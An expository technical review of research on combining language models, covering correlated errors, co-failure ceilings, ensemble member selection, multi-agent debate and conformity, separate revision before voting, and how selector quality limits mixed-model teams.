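Even when models from different families make less correlated errors, the benefit can be small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often both accepted the same false claim. They used a probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind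 of probe, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula for joint errors explains why. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a 20% error rate, they jointly accept 9.8% of false claims when ρ is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Cutting each model's error rate to about 17%, with ρ still at 0.36, would reduce joint acceptance just as much. In the experiments, joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs, so the choice of particular models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

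### The co-failure ceiling

A vote or router can't be right on a question that every member misses, so its accuracy can't exceed one minus the co-failure rate, which is the share of such questions. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studies this ceiling across 67 models from 21 providers. A vote or router can improve on the best member by at most that member's error rate minus the co-failure rate. If the best member misses 12% of the questions and every member misses the same 5%, the limit is 7 percentage points.

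Researchers more often report the average correlation between pairs of models' errors. With three or more models, that number does not determine the co-failure rate. Here are two invented pools of three models, A, B and C, each tested on 100 questions. This is the first pool:

| Which models are wrong | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Only A | 10 |
| Only B | 10 |
| Only C | 10 |
| All three | 10 |

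And this is the second:

| Which models are wrong | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| A and B | 10 |
| A and C | 10 |
| B and C | 10 |

In each of two example pools, three models answer 100 questions. Each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on 10, so every pair has an error correlation of 0.375. The co-failure rate, the share of questions that all three models get wrong, is 10% in the first pool and zero in the second, so a perfect selector would score 90% on the first and 100% on the second. If the questions are yes-or-no, a majority vote scores 90% on the first pool but only 70% on the second, which is below the 80% that each model scores alone.

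Chen simulated how often all 67 models would fail together if only the pairwise correlations mattered. The simulation draws each model's hidden score on each question from a bell curve and counts the answer as wrong if the score falls below a cut-off that matches the model's error rate. It correlates the scores so that each pair of models fails together about as often as it really did. On MATH-500, the simulation predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3% of questions, but they all failed on 5.2% (17 of 330). Chen concluded in June 2026 that the models shared blind spots that pairwise correlations can't capture.

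An audit traced 16 of those 17 blind spots to grading errors, such as an answer key containing "x=5" that no reply could match, and the last one to a truncated answer. Chen corrected the figures in September on the study's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), and the co-failure rate is now 0 out of 330.

A question with a faulty answer key looks like a blind spot shared by all the models, because every model is marked wrong on it. Suppose 5% of questions have a faulty key and models otherwise fail independently 20% of the time. Two models then fail together on 5% + 95% × 0.2² = 8.8% of questions. Ten models fail together on 5.0%, and adding more can't lower the rate below 5%.

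The audit also removed most of the study's other joint failures. The June version had reported that every model failed on 10 of 79 graduate-level science questions asked without answer options. Most of the ten made no sense without their options, and at least one model was right on each of the 54 questions that did make sense without them. Every model had also appeared to fail on 5 of 63 programming problems, but at least one model solved each problem once the checker accepted every correct output. The one remaining joint failure was on an MMLU-Pro question that separate raters also found ambiguous in a human-style review.

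The mathematical ceiling on a selector's accuracy still holds, but it is now close to 100% on these benchmarks. On the corrected MATH-500 data, the best single model scores 98.8%, so a selector could add at most 1.2 points. In the June data, the best model scored 83.6%, and a selector could have added up to 11.2 points.

Other counts of questions that every model missed deserve the same suspicion. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 of its models missed 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, about 1.3%. On some of these, every model chose the same wrong option, which could mean either that the models share a misconception or that the answer key is wrong.

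Reaching a high ceiling requires knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tested this with 15 models on a mixture of four benchmarks, where the best model scored 92.3% and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. A router trained to predict which model would be right scored 90.6% on held-out questions, against 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and had it choose, but it sent every question to the same model. Some questions came from MATH-500, so faulty grading may have affected these scores too.

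### Choosing the members

Suppose models A and B each miss 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and 12 of those are the same. They agree on the right answer 72 times, agree on the wrong one 12 times and disagree on 16 questions. In a majority vote, a third model can change the result only on those 16:

| Third model | Accuracy alone | Right on the 16 disputed questions | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
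| C | 80% | 6 | 78% |
| D | 65% | 12 | 84% |

Model D is much less accurate than C but far more useful as a third model alongside A and B, because it is right where they disagree. If the models' errors were independent, a third model would be as accurate on the disputed questions as on any others, so the more accurate candidate would always be the better choice.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that when models make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, the best group of any given size consists of the most accurate models. The proof assumes that the combining rule gives each model the right weight. A plain majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. If three independent members are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time.

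They also calculate how well an unlimited number of models can do when their errors are correlated. They use the same kind of hidden scores as Chen's simulation and assume that all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated. Each score has a part that all the models share, which works like the difficulty of the question, and a part of its own:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

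Both parts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model is wrong when its score falls below a cut-off. With enough models, the separate parts average out. Most of the models are then wrong whenever √ρ times the shared part falls below the cut-off, which gives:

lowest possible error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

ε is each model's error rate, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve is below x. ρ is the correlation between the models' hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between their errors. For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the floor is about 5% when ρ is 0.25, 13% when it is 0.55 and 19% when it is 0.9.

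To choose members, Turkmen and colleagues start with the most accurate model and repeatedly add the one whose answers give the most new information about the truth, given the answers already in the group. They tested this on medical exam questions that they had converted to yes-or-no form, with 12 models whose hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.55. They compared it with two simpler rules. The members listed are the first four that each rule picked, and the errors are for about five members:

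| Rule | First four members | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini | 17.0% |
| Most new information | GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 | 16.3% |
| Accurate, with a penalty for repeating other members | GPT-5-chat, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1-nano, Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 17.3% |

Choosing models by accuracy selected four from OpenAI, whose errors overlap heavily. The penalty for repetition selected models that are right only 66% to 71% of the time, because a weak model's errors make it look different. The new-information rule avoided both problems, but its advantage was small. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the questions in the run that the paper lists in detail, and five well-chosen models improved on that by only about half a percentage point.

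On MMLU, the best group of six models had an error of 14.1%, compared with about 15% for GPT-4.1 alone. Using all 13 raised the error to 17.1%. The combining rule looks up which answer was usually right for each pattern of votes, and 13 yes-or-no votes can form 8,192 patterns. Many of those patterns appeared rarely or never in the roughly 8,000 training examples.

*SLM-MUX* (2025), a method for combining small models, instead looks for the group of models most likely to produce at least one right answer, with a penalty for models that confidently contradict a right one. Both methods need questions with marked answers, unlike Tieman and Markou's compression score, which compares how models write.

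In Chen's study, a plain vote among three models scored on average 10 points below the best of the three on MMLU-Pro, across all 455 trios of the 15 models. To test whether variety helps when the members are about equally good, Chen then took six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on that benchmark. Combining answers from three different models beat combining three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points, and did better in all 60 random splits of the data. The error correlation was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one.

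### Two mixed agents against sixteen alike

The strongest claim for mixing comes from Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They tested teams of up to 16 agents, where an agent is one run of a model with its own prompt. The agents used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three small open models, on seven benchmarks. By varying the models and the personas separately, they could compare the effects of each on a vote:

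| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 16 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, no personas | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models, different personas | 2 | 76.9% |

Giving a single model different personas raised the best accuracy by half a point, while combining different models without personas raised it by 6 points. Adding personas to the mixed-model teams raised it by another 5 points, which is odd given how little they helped a single model. The paper's tables are also slightly inconsistent, as the mixed teams' accuracy is 2 to 4 points higher in another table.

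The two rows for a single model are averages over three separate teams, one for each model, so the table shows that a mixed team beats the average single-model team, which is much easier than beating the best one. Yang and colleagues plot each model's votes on all seven benchmarks but tabulate exact scores for each model only on Formal Logic, a set of 126 multiple-choice questions. On that benchmark, with no personas and four or more agents, the mixed vote beat the best single model's vote by 4 to 6 points, so averaging does not explain all of the mixed team's advantage. With personas, the mixed vote won at three of the five team sizes and lost at two, and its average lead was 1.6 points, or two questions.

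They also report that when teams debated before answering, the mixed team beat the best single model by as much as 14.3 points, with eight agents. The best single model in the debates, Mistral-7B, scored 38.9%. In plain votes of the same size, the best single model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 52.4% and the mixed team scored 55.6%, a lead of only about 3 points.

The single-agent baseline is even harder to trust. On GSM8K, a single agent scored 50.8% and a vote of two agents without personas scored 86.5%. Repeated attempts can't explain that jump. If one attempt is right 50.8% of the time, two attempts from the same source include a correct answer at most 1 − 0.492² = 75.8% of the time, so even a perfect selector would fall short of 86.5%.

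The single agent must therefore differ from the team in some other way, such as its model, prompt or scoring, but the paper doesn't explain how. The baseline may come from a weak model, and the team of two may include a stronger one. Alibaba reports about 92% on GSM8K for Qwen-2.5-7B, higher than the two-agent vote scored. The two-agent teams beat the single agent by an average of 7.5 points across the seven benchmarks, and GSM8K accounts for 5.1 of those points.

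Another result suggests that the scoring may be part of the cause. GPT-5-mini scored between 0% and 6% on Formal Logic without personas and between 35% and 55% with them. Guessing would score 25%, so the scoring software probably failed to find most of the answers in the replies without personas. The personas may have mainly changed the format of the replies.

Yang and colleagues explain their results by the number of effective channels, meaning independent sources of evidence, in a team's answers. In their theory, each channel has a fixed chance, α, of uncovering any piece of the evidence needed for the answer, so K channels leave at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty. With α at 0.5, three channels leave at most an eighth. The theory explains why gains shrink as a team grows, but it assumes that a channel either reveals evidence or adds nothing. It therefore leaves out the main danger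 in a real vote, that a bad member can mislead the team.

A measure called K* estimates the number of channels from the texts alone, by applying the Vendi score's formula to embeddings of the agents' answers. On ARC-Challenge, using different personas raised K* by 0.15 and the vote's accuracy by 0.2 points, while using different models raised K* by 0.04 and accuracy by 2.5 points. Choosing between them by K* would therefore have favoured personas, the less useful kind of variety.

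Counting only the variety among right answers predicted accuracy better than K* did. Together with team size and type, it explained 39% of the variation in accuracy, while K* explained 21%. But measuring variety this way requires an answer key, and some of the link with accuracy is probably automatic, because a more accurate team has more right answers to count.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

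*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option legal questions that experts had checked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and a vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

Manrique and colleagues blame shared errors for the vote's failure to beat the best model. When several models missed a question, an average of 87% of them chose the same wrong option. But the models also differed greatly in quality, from 57.7% to 90.5%, and the vote counted them all equally. Four models scored above the vote and eleven below it. The vote beat the models' average score of 74.6% by almost 10 points, which would be a clear success for mixing by the standard Yang and colleagues use in their main comparison. Manrique and colleagues do not report a vote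 among only the four strongest models, which all scored at least 85.6%. Such a vote would be a fairer test of whether variety can beat the best model.

The 98.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time.

All 15 models got the same five questions wrong, and problems with the questions may explain at least some of these errors. One question depended on a legal document that the prompt left out, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. The correct option for the other two was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a more specific answer instead.

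Manrique and colleagues conclude that no method of combining the answers without an answer key can recover the correct answers in the pool. Their results don't establish this, because they tested only a vote of all 15. A better selector might do more with a varied pool. In *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026), a mixed team with a judge model won 81% of comparisons with a single-model baseline, while a uniform team won 51%.

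## Letting attempts read and criticise one another

A vote counts only final answers, not the reasoning behind them. In the pool of five about numbers divisible by 2 or by 5, the attempt that answered 50 might have explained that multiples of ten don't count. Reading that explanation could have convinced a model that had missed the words "but not by both". But if the models read one another's attempts, the model that answered 50 would also read three attempts that answered 60, and it might change its answer.

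### How a debate works

Researchers call this kind of exchange multi-agent debate. Yilun Du and colleagues set out its standard form in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Several agents, usually copies of one model, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with the other agents' answers and reasoning.
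3. Each agent writes a new answer, which may repeat or change its earlier one.
4. After a set number of rounds of steps 2 and 3, a plurality vote decides.

In some variants, each agent reads only a few of the others' answers, or a central agent reads everything and writes the next answer. In a two-agent design called Multi-Persona, an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" argues against it, and a judge model decides. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of 141 studies, finds that most researchers use a design in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote settles the result. They adopted it by convention, without systematically comparing it with the alternatives.

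Debate takes much more computation than voting. Five agents that revise twice write fifteen answers, three times as many as a vote of five needs. If every agent also reads all the answers from the previous round, five agents read 25 answers per round in total, and thirty agents read 900. *iMAD* (2025), which proposes starting a debate only when it is likely to help, notes that the first answer is often already right, so the debate only adds computation. In other cases the debate can't correct a wrong answer, or it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

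### Debate compared with a plain vote

In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several kinds of debate with several simpler methods on seven sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-3.5. They plotted accuracy against cost instead of giving every method the same budget. On MedQA, which has 1,273 medical exam questions, the best configuration of Yilun Du's debate scored 64%, while self-consistency and a single attempt each scored 60%. Medprompt, a voting method that shows the model worked examples and varies how it presents the question, scored 65% and cost less.

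Those scores overstate how well every method performs, because each is the best of several configurations on the test questions. When Smit and colleagues chose the configurations using other datasets of the same kind, self-consistency and Medprompt did best on the medical questions. On the non-medical questions, only self-consistency and Multi-Persona beat a single attempt.

Debate was very sensitive to how readily the agents agreed. Smit and colleagues told agents to agree with one another a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical questions, raising this percentage improved Multi-Persona by about 15 points and Yilun Du's debate by about 5. A setting of 90% moved Multi-Persona from the worst method on MedQA to the best. However, those questions came from MedQA itself, so the researchers tuned the setting on part of the test. At 90% agreement, the agent playing the devil also does little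 debating. On a set of 50 trick arithmetic questions, where the intuitive answer is usually wrong, more disagreement worked better.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the gain from voting from the gain from talking. They scored a vote over five agents' first answers, then scored the vote again after the agents had debated. These are average accuracies over seven benchmarks:

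| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds, every agent reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Two rounds, every agent reads only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Five rounds, every agent reads all the others | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting alone raised Qwen's score by 4.9 points and Llama's by 10.4. Two rounds of debate then lowered each score by about 3 points, although debate used three times as many answers as voting.

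Qwen's whole loss under debate comes from one benchmark of simple sums, where the vote got 99% right and two rounds of debate got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the vote and the debate both average about 73%. Llama's debate scored 2.5 points below its vote on those six, so debate did not improve on voting for either model.

Choi and colleagues also tried a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on two benchmarks, and the vote and the best debates again scored within a point of each other. Debates among agents with different personas did slightly better than the vote in one case, scoring up to 84.2% against 82.4% on 272 professional medicine questions, a difference of five questions. On GSM8K, the same kind of debate scored at most 89.0%, while the vote scored 93.7%.

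### Why talking may not help on average

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical explanation. They model an agent's belief as if it came from counting answers the agent had already seen. Suppose the count is six right and four wrong, so the agent answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three of them are right, which makes 9 right out of 15, still 60%. In a single debate, the belief can rise to 10 out of 15, or 67%, if four are right, or fall to 7 out of 15, or 47%, if only one is.

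Each debate can therefore drift either way, but the average over many debates doesn't change, which makes the process a martingale. The vote still gets worse, because the agents all lean towards whatever the first round happened to produce, which makes their later answers less independent than their first ones.

The conclusion depends on agents counting answers and ignoring arguments. If right arguments persuade more often than wrong ones, average accuracy rises. Choi and colleagues found that their agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that arguments had little effect in these debates. The results on the sums fit the model poorly. After five rounds of debate, Qwen's vote scored 67% on them, well below the 81% of a single attempt, so the agents were probably misleading one another.

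To see how much a debate could gain from protecting right answers, they also tested an idealised version in which any agent that ever gave the right answer kept it. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%, but it requires an answer key. Two practical substitutes use the majority answer instead. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the majority, and in the other, it adopts the majority answer 30% of the time. Both raised Qwen's two-round average from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

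### Good arguments and conformity

An argument can spread because it is right or because many agents share it. Fortuna and Bertalanič give an example of each from their revision experiments with small models. They chose each example at random from the cases that met a rule set in advance, so the examples show that both happen but not how often.

In the first example, two copies of Llama-3.1-8B had to work out how many logs keep a house above freezing point. The temperature is 12 degrees, it must reach 32, and each log adds 5, so the answer is 4. Both copies answered 6. One had answered before reasoning, as the prompt required, and then correctly worked out 4 in its explanation. The other had made a real mistake. In the next round, both answered 4 and gave the first copy's explanation.

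In the second, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B estimated how long a line the people of Australia would form if they joined hands. The answer key gives about 46 million metres. Four copies answered between 2.5 and 4 million, mostly because they lost a factor of ten after multiplying correctly. The fifth answered 25 million, which was much closer. After reading the other answers, it divided its own correct product by ten and changed its answer to 4 million, citing the majority's estimates as its reason. The prompt included an instruction that consensus was not the goal.

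The two questions differ in how easily a reader can check the answer. Anyone can verify that four logs add 20 degrees, so a correct argument has an advantage over a wrong one. An estimate gives a reader less to check, so it is tempting to judge it by how many agents support it.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured conformity directly. Eight models of up to 9 billion parameters stated how likely they thought a claim was, read another agent's view, and stated it again, in 73,080 controlled exchanges. The claims included fifteen true ones and fifteen popular falsehoods, such as goldfish having a three-second memory. Dhayalkar summarised each exchange with a weight:

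weight = (new view − old view) / (other agent's view − old view)

Models responded to another view by moving partway towards it, past it or away from it. If a model at 60% reads a view of 80% and moves to 70%, the weight is 0.5. If it moves to 90%, the weight is 1.5, and its new view is more extreme than either original view. If it moves to 50%, the weight is −0.5.

Many models also drifted in one direction whatever the evidence, and this drift accumulates. If each exchange raises the average belief by one percentage point, a group that starts at 30% reaches certainty after 70 exchanges. Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents using the measured behaviour, and for four of the eight models the groups became confident that false claims were true. The outcome depended heavily on the wording of the messages and the model's own drift, but hardly at all on who could read whom. The models were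 small and exchanged opinions rather than worked solutions, so the result suggests a risk of conformity on questions that agents can't check. The small effect of who reads whom still fits Choi and colleagues' finding that agents did about as well reading some of the others as reading all of them.

Changing the purpose of the debate may reduce both problems. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that agents assigned to opposite sides write misleading messages to win, while agents told to reach a consensus drop useful disagreements too early. They designed a collaborative version that encourages agents to share truthful and informative points. With pairs of different models, it beat earlier kinds of debate on tasks such as finding errors.

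### A second chance to reason

The large gains from revision that Fortuna and Bertalanič found seem to contradict Choi and colleagues. The main difference is that their prompt demanded an answer before any reasoning. The copies then saw their own previous reply and those of the others, cut to 120 tokens each, and could keep or change their answers. These are the scores of teams of five copies, averaged over 13 models, or ten for the estimates:

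| Questions | Vote before revision | Vote after two rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 34.1% | 61.9% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.7% | 32.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.9% | 55.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Fermi problems (within a factor of ten) | 32.9% | 32.6% |

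Reading more attempts barely increased the gain, which suggests that the gain does not come from seeing many viewpoints. On GSM8K, a team of two, where each copy read one other attempt, gained 26.5 points, while a team of thirty, where each copy read 29 others, gained 26.6. The gain also rises with the amount of working-out the questions need. It is largest for calculations, small for recall and absent for rough estimates.

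The answer-first prompt offers a simpler explanation. A copy that gave a wrong answer before working through the problem could read its own working during revision and correct itself, as the first copy did with the logs. Fortuna and Bertalanič also gave a single agent five times as many tokens, with no other agents' answers to read, and its GSM8K accuracy rose by 12.4 points, nearly half the gain from revision.

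Two other facts make this less certain. The experiment had no teams that revised without reading other attempts, so it can't directly separate the effect of reading from the effect of revising. Also, all 29 copies were of one model, and their right and wrong answers were so strongly correlated that one other copy may already have supplied most of what the rest could offer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reading a different model's attempts would be useless.

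The two models that already reasoned before answering gained 3.2 and 6.7 points over the five sets of right-or-wrong questions, compared with an average of 12.5 for the other eleven. These smaller gains don't clearly add support, because the two models had fewer errors to begin with and removed 21% and 26% of them, while the others removed about 20%.

Choi and colleagues' GSM8K results are better evidence. A single attempt by Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.1%, so the model clearly had room to reason from the start. A vote of five attempts scored 94.0%. Debate, in which attempts are revised with the others' answers in view, lowered that to 88.7% after two rounds and 83.3% after five.

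Very large teams also did slightly worse than smaller ones in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments. After revision, GSM8K accuracy peaked at 62.0% with seven copies and fell to 60.9% with thirty. Across all five question sets, six of the 13 models did significantly worse with thirty copies than with five, three did better and four were unchanged. Fortuna and Bertalanič suggest that when several copies share a wrong intermediate result, the others tend to adopt it.

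### Revising separately and then voting

If the benefit comes mostly from a second chance to reason, a model could revise each attempt without seeing the others. The attempts would stay independent, so a vote could still cancel mistakes that only a few of them make.

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, tested this with eight attempts per question. In each of four rounds, the model continued or rewrote the attempt, wrote a critique of it, and corrected it in light of the critique. A plurality vote over the eight final versions then decided. Each cell gives the score of a vote over eight ordinary attempts and then the score after separate revision:

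| Model | MATH-500 | AMC (40 contest problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.4% → 58.0% | 17.5% → 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% → 56.2% | 22.5% → 32.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 59.2% → 65.8% | 27.5% → 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.0% → 81.6% | 60.0% → 67.5% |

Both methods use eight attempts, but each revised attempt takes 13 calls to the model, so the eight take 104 calls, compared with eight for the vote. A fair comparison would use a vote over 104 ordinary attempts, which Bilal and colleagues didn't run. Votes over one model's attempts usually gain little beyond the first few, so a larger vote is unlikely to have closed the gap of almost 29 points for the smallest model, though it could well have closed the gap of 2.6 points for the strongest one.

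Most of the benefit seems to come from working through the problem again rather than from the critiques. Without critiques, the smallest model still scored 55.6% on MATH-500, so they added only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they added 1.2 points.

Bilal and colleagues found that individual corrections were unreliable and that some changed right answers to wrong ones, but voting hid many of these errors because they occurred in only one or two attempts. The revised attempts also remained varied through all four rounds. In a debate, an agent can pass its mistake on to the others before the vote. A mistake that most attempts share can still survive Bilal and colleagues' method, as it can survive any vote, because the model's critiques may contain it too.

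### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

A reasoning model can also argue with itself within one attempt, using phrases such as "wait, that can't be right". *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* proposes that such models reason well because training has taught them to simulate a discussion among several people. The researchers tested this by comparing written reasoning traces, altering a model's internal activity, and training small models.

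They collected traces on 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and following instructions. They compared each of two models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with an ordinary model built from the same base. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four kinds of conversational behaviour in each trace: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them.

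After controlling for the problem and trace length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than the ordinary model's to ask and answer questions repeatedly, and 21 points more likely to keep shifting perspective. For QwQ, the differences were 46 and 38 points. R1 also did these things more often on harder problems. This is good evidence that reasoning models write more conversationally, but a comparison of traces can't show that the style makes them more accurate.

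It is less clear that the traces contain distinct "perspectives". The judge model also estimated how many speakers each trace contained and filled in a personality questionnaire for each one. To check the judge's accuracy, the researchers tested it on 1,196 transcripts of public debates between people, with the speakers' names removed. Its speaker counts closely tracked the true counts (rank correlation 0.86). It assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four.

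That check shows that the judge can tell speakers apart when there are several, but a model's trace has no true number of speakers to compare with, and the judge had instructions to look for them. The counts of behaviours are more reliable. A second judge model agreed with them well, and so did a human rater, though less closely for questions and reconciliation. But the definition of conflicting perspectives includes remarks such as "wait, that can't be right", which could equally come from one author checking a sum. Much of what the researchers call a society may therefore be ordinary self-checking.

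The second test changed a model's behaviour directly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, on a small model trained on R1's reasoning. They picked a feature that is active at expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles. In these puzzles, the goal is to make a target number from given ones. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

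Strengthening the surprise feature raised accuracy on Countdown puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. The feature therefore affects reasoning, but the link to conversation is weaker, because strengthening random conversational features helped by only 4.2 points more than strengthening random other ones. Strengthening the surprise feature also led the model to check its results against the target about six more times per puzzle. That habit helps in Countdown because the model can verify any attempt with simple arithmetic and try again. When the model can't check an answer, it has less basis for stopping at the right perspective.

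The third test used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, rewarding it for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts of perspective became more common during training, although they were not rewarded, while reconciliation hardly increased.

The researchers then gave small models 500 worked examples before this practice. One group saw dialogues among two to four characters, and the other saw the same problems solved by a single voice. Early in training, the Qwen model scored about 38% with dialogues and 28% with monologues. The gap was larger and lasted longer for a Llama model of the same size, which after 150 steps scored 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues. The Qwen model given no examples eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly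 sped up learning.

The examples differ in more than the number of speakers. In the sample dialogue, the characters reach 20, notice that they need 32, and recalculate. The sample monologue goes straight to the solution and confirms it. The dialogues therefore also taught the models to recover from a failed attempt, which is most of the skill in Countdown. A comparison with monologues that include failed attempts would show whether the extra speakers matter, but the study didn't include one.

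## Choosing one answer from the pool

Debate and revision change the attempts in a pool, but most systems pick one attempt without changing any. The value of variety then depends on how well the system picks.

### Selector quality

Maryanskyy places selectors on a scale from 0, for a random pick, to 1, for always picking the best attempt. Let M be the average quality of the attempts in a pool and O the quality of the best one, both averaged over many questions. Selector quality, s, is how far the selector gets from M towards O:

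s = (quality of the chosen answer − M) / (O − M)

Rearranging this gives the expected result:

quality of the chosen answer = sO + (1 − s)M

On questions with right and wrong answers, M is the accuracy of a single attempt, O is pass@N, and the selection loss is (1 − s)(O − M).

In Komiyama and colleagues' results for five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, the vote on AIME 2025 covered 9.1 of the 14.7 points between a random pick and a perfect selector, so s was 0.62. The same model and kind of vote gave an s of only 0.13 on GPQA Diamond, where wrong answers often agree. The value of s is negative when a popular wrong answer makes a vote worse than a random pick.

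The formula for the result follows from the definition of s, although Maryanskyy presents it as a modelling assumption. The assumption is that s stays the same when the pool changes. Komiyama and colleagues' figures suggest that s can change a great deal, at least for votes.

### How good the selector has to be

Suppose a developer's best model has a quality of 0.70. A mixed team that includes weaker models has an average quality of 0.60, but the best of its attempts averages 0.85. Choosing from the team gives 0.60 + 0.25s, which is more than 0.70 only if s is above 0.40. In general, with B for the quality of the best single source:

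threshold = (B − M) / (O − M)

Below the threshold, the developer should use the best model alone.

The same arithmetic applies to adding one more model. If a weak model raises O from 0.85 to 0.87 but lowers M from 0.60 to 0.56, the result changes by 0.02s − 0.04(1 − s), which is positive only if s is above 0.67. A selector that was good enough for the original team may therefore not be good enough for the larger one.

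The threshold of 0.40 is too low, however, because it compares a team of several attempts with a single attempt by the best model. Maryanskyy justifies this by assuming that repeated runs of one model are so alike that a selector has nothing to choose from. The assumption was false for GPT-OSS-20B, whose pass@5 on AIME was almost 15 points above its single-attempt accuracy.

Suppose instead that repeated runs of the best model have an average quality of 0.70 and that the best of them averages 0.78. The same selector would get 0.70 + 0.08s from this pool. The mixed team is better when:

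0.60 + 0.25s > 0.70 + 0.08s

This requires an s above 0.10/0.17, or about 0.59. If the best of the repeated runs averaged 0.85, as the mixed team's does, the mixed team could at most match the repeated runs, and only with a perfect selector.

### One team, three ways of choosing

Maryanskyy's experiment used 42 open-ended tasks, six each in coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, maths and logic, reasoning, science, and summarising. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer to every task. In one condition, a panel of three other models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3) compared the answers in pairs and picked one. In another, the three models that wrote the answers voted for the best one, with ties broken at random. In a third, Claude Sonnet merged the three answers into a new one.

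The panel then compared each final answer with a baseline, the best answer from a run that used only Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means that the two were level. Because the panel had also picked some of the answers it was now scoring, Maryanskyy repeated the scoring with two models that had taken no part in the choice:

| Writers | Method | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
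| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Judge panel | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Vote by the writers | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judge panel | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini, Claude Haiku | Judge panel | 0.929 | 0.726 |

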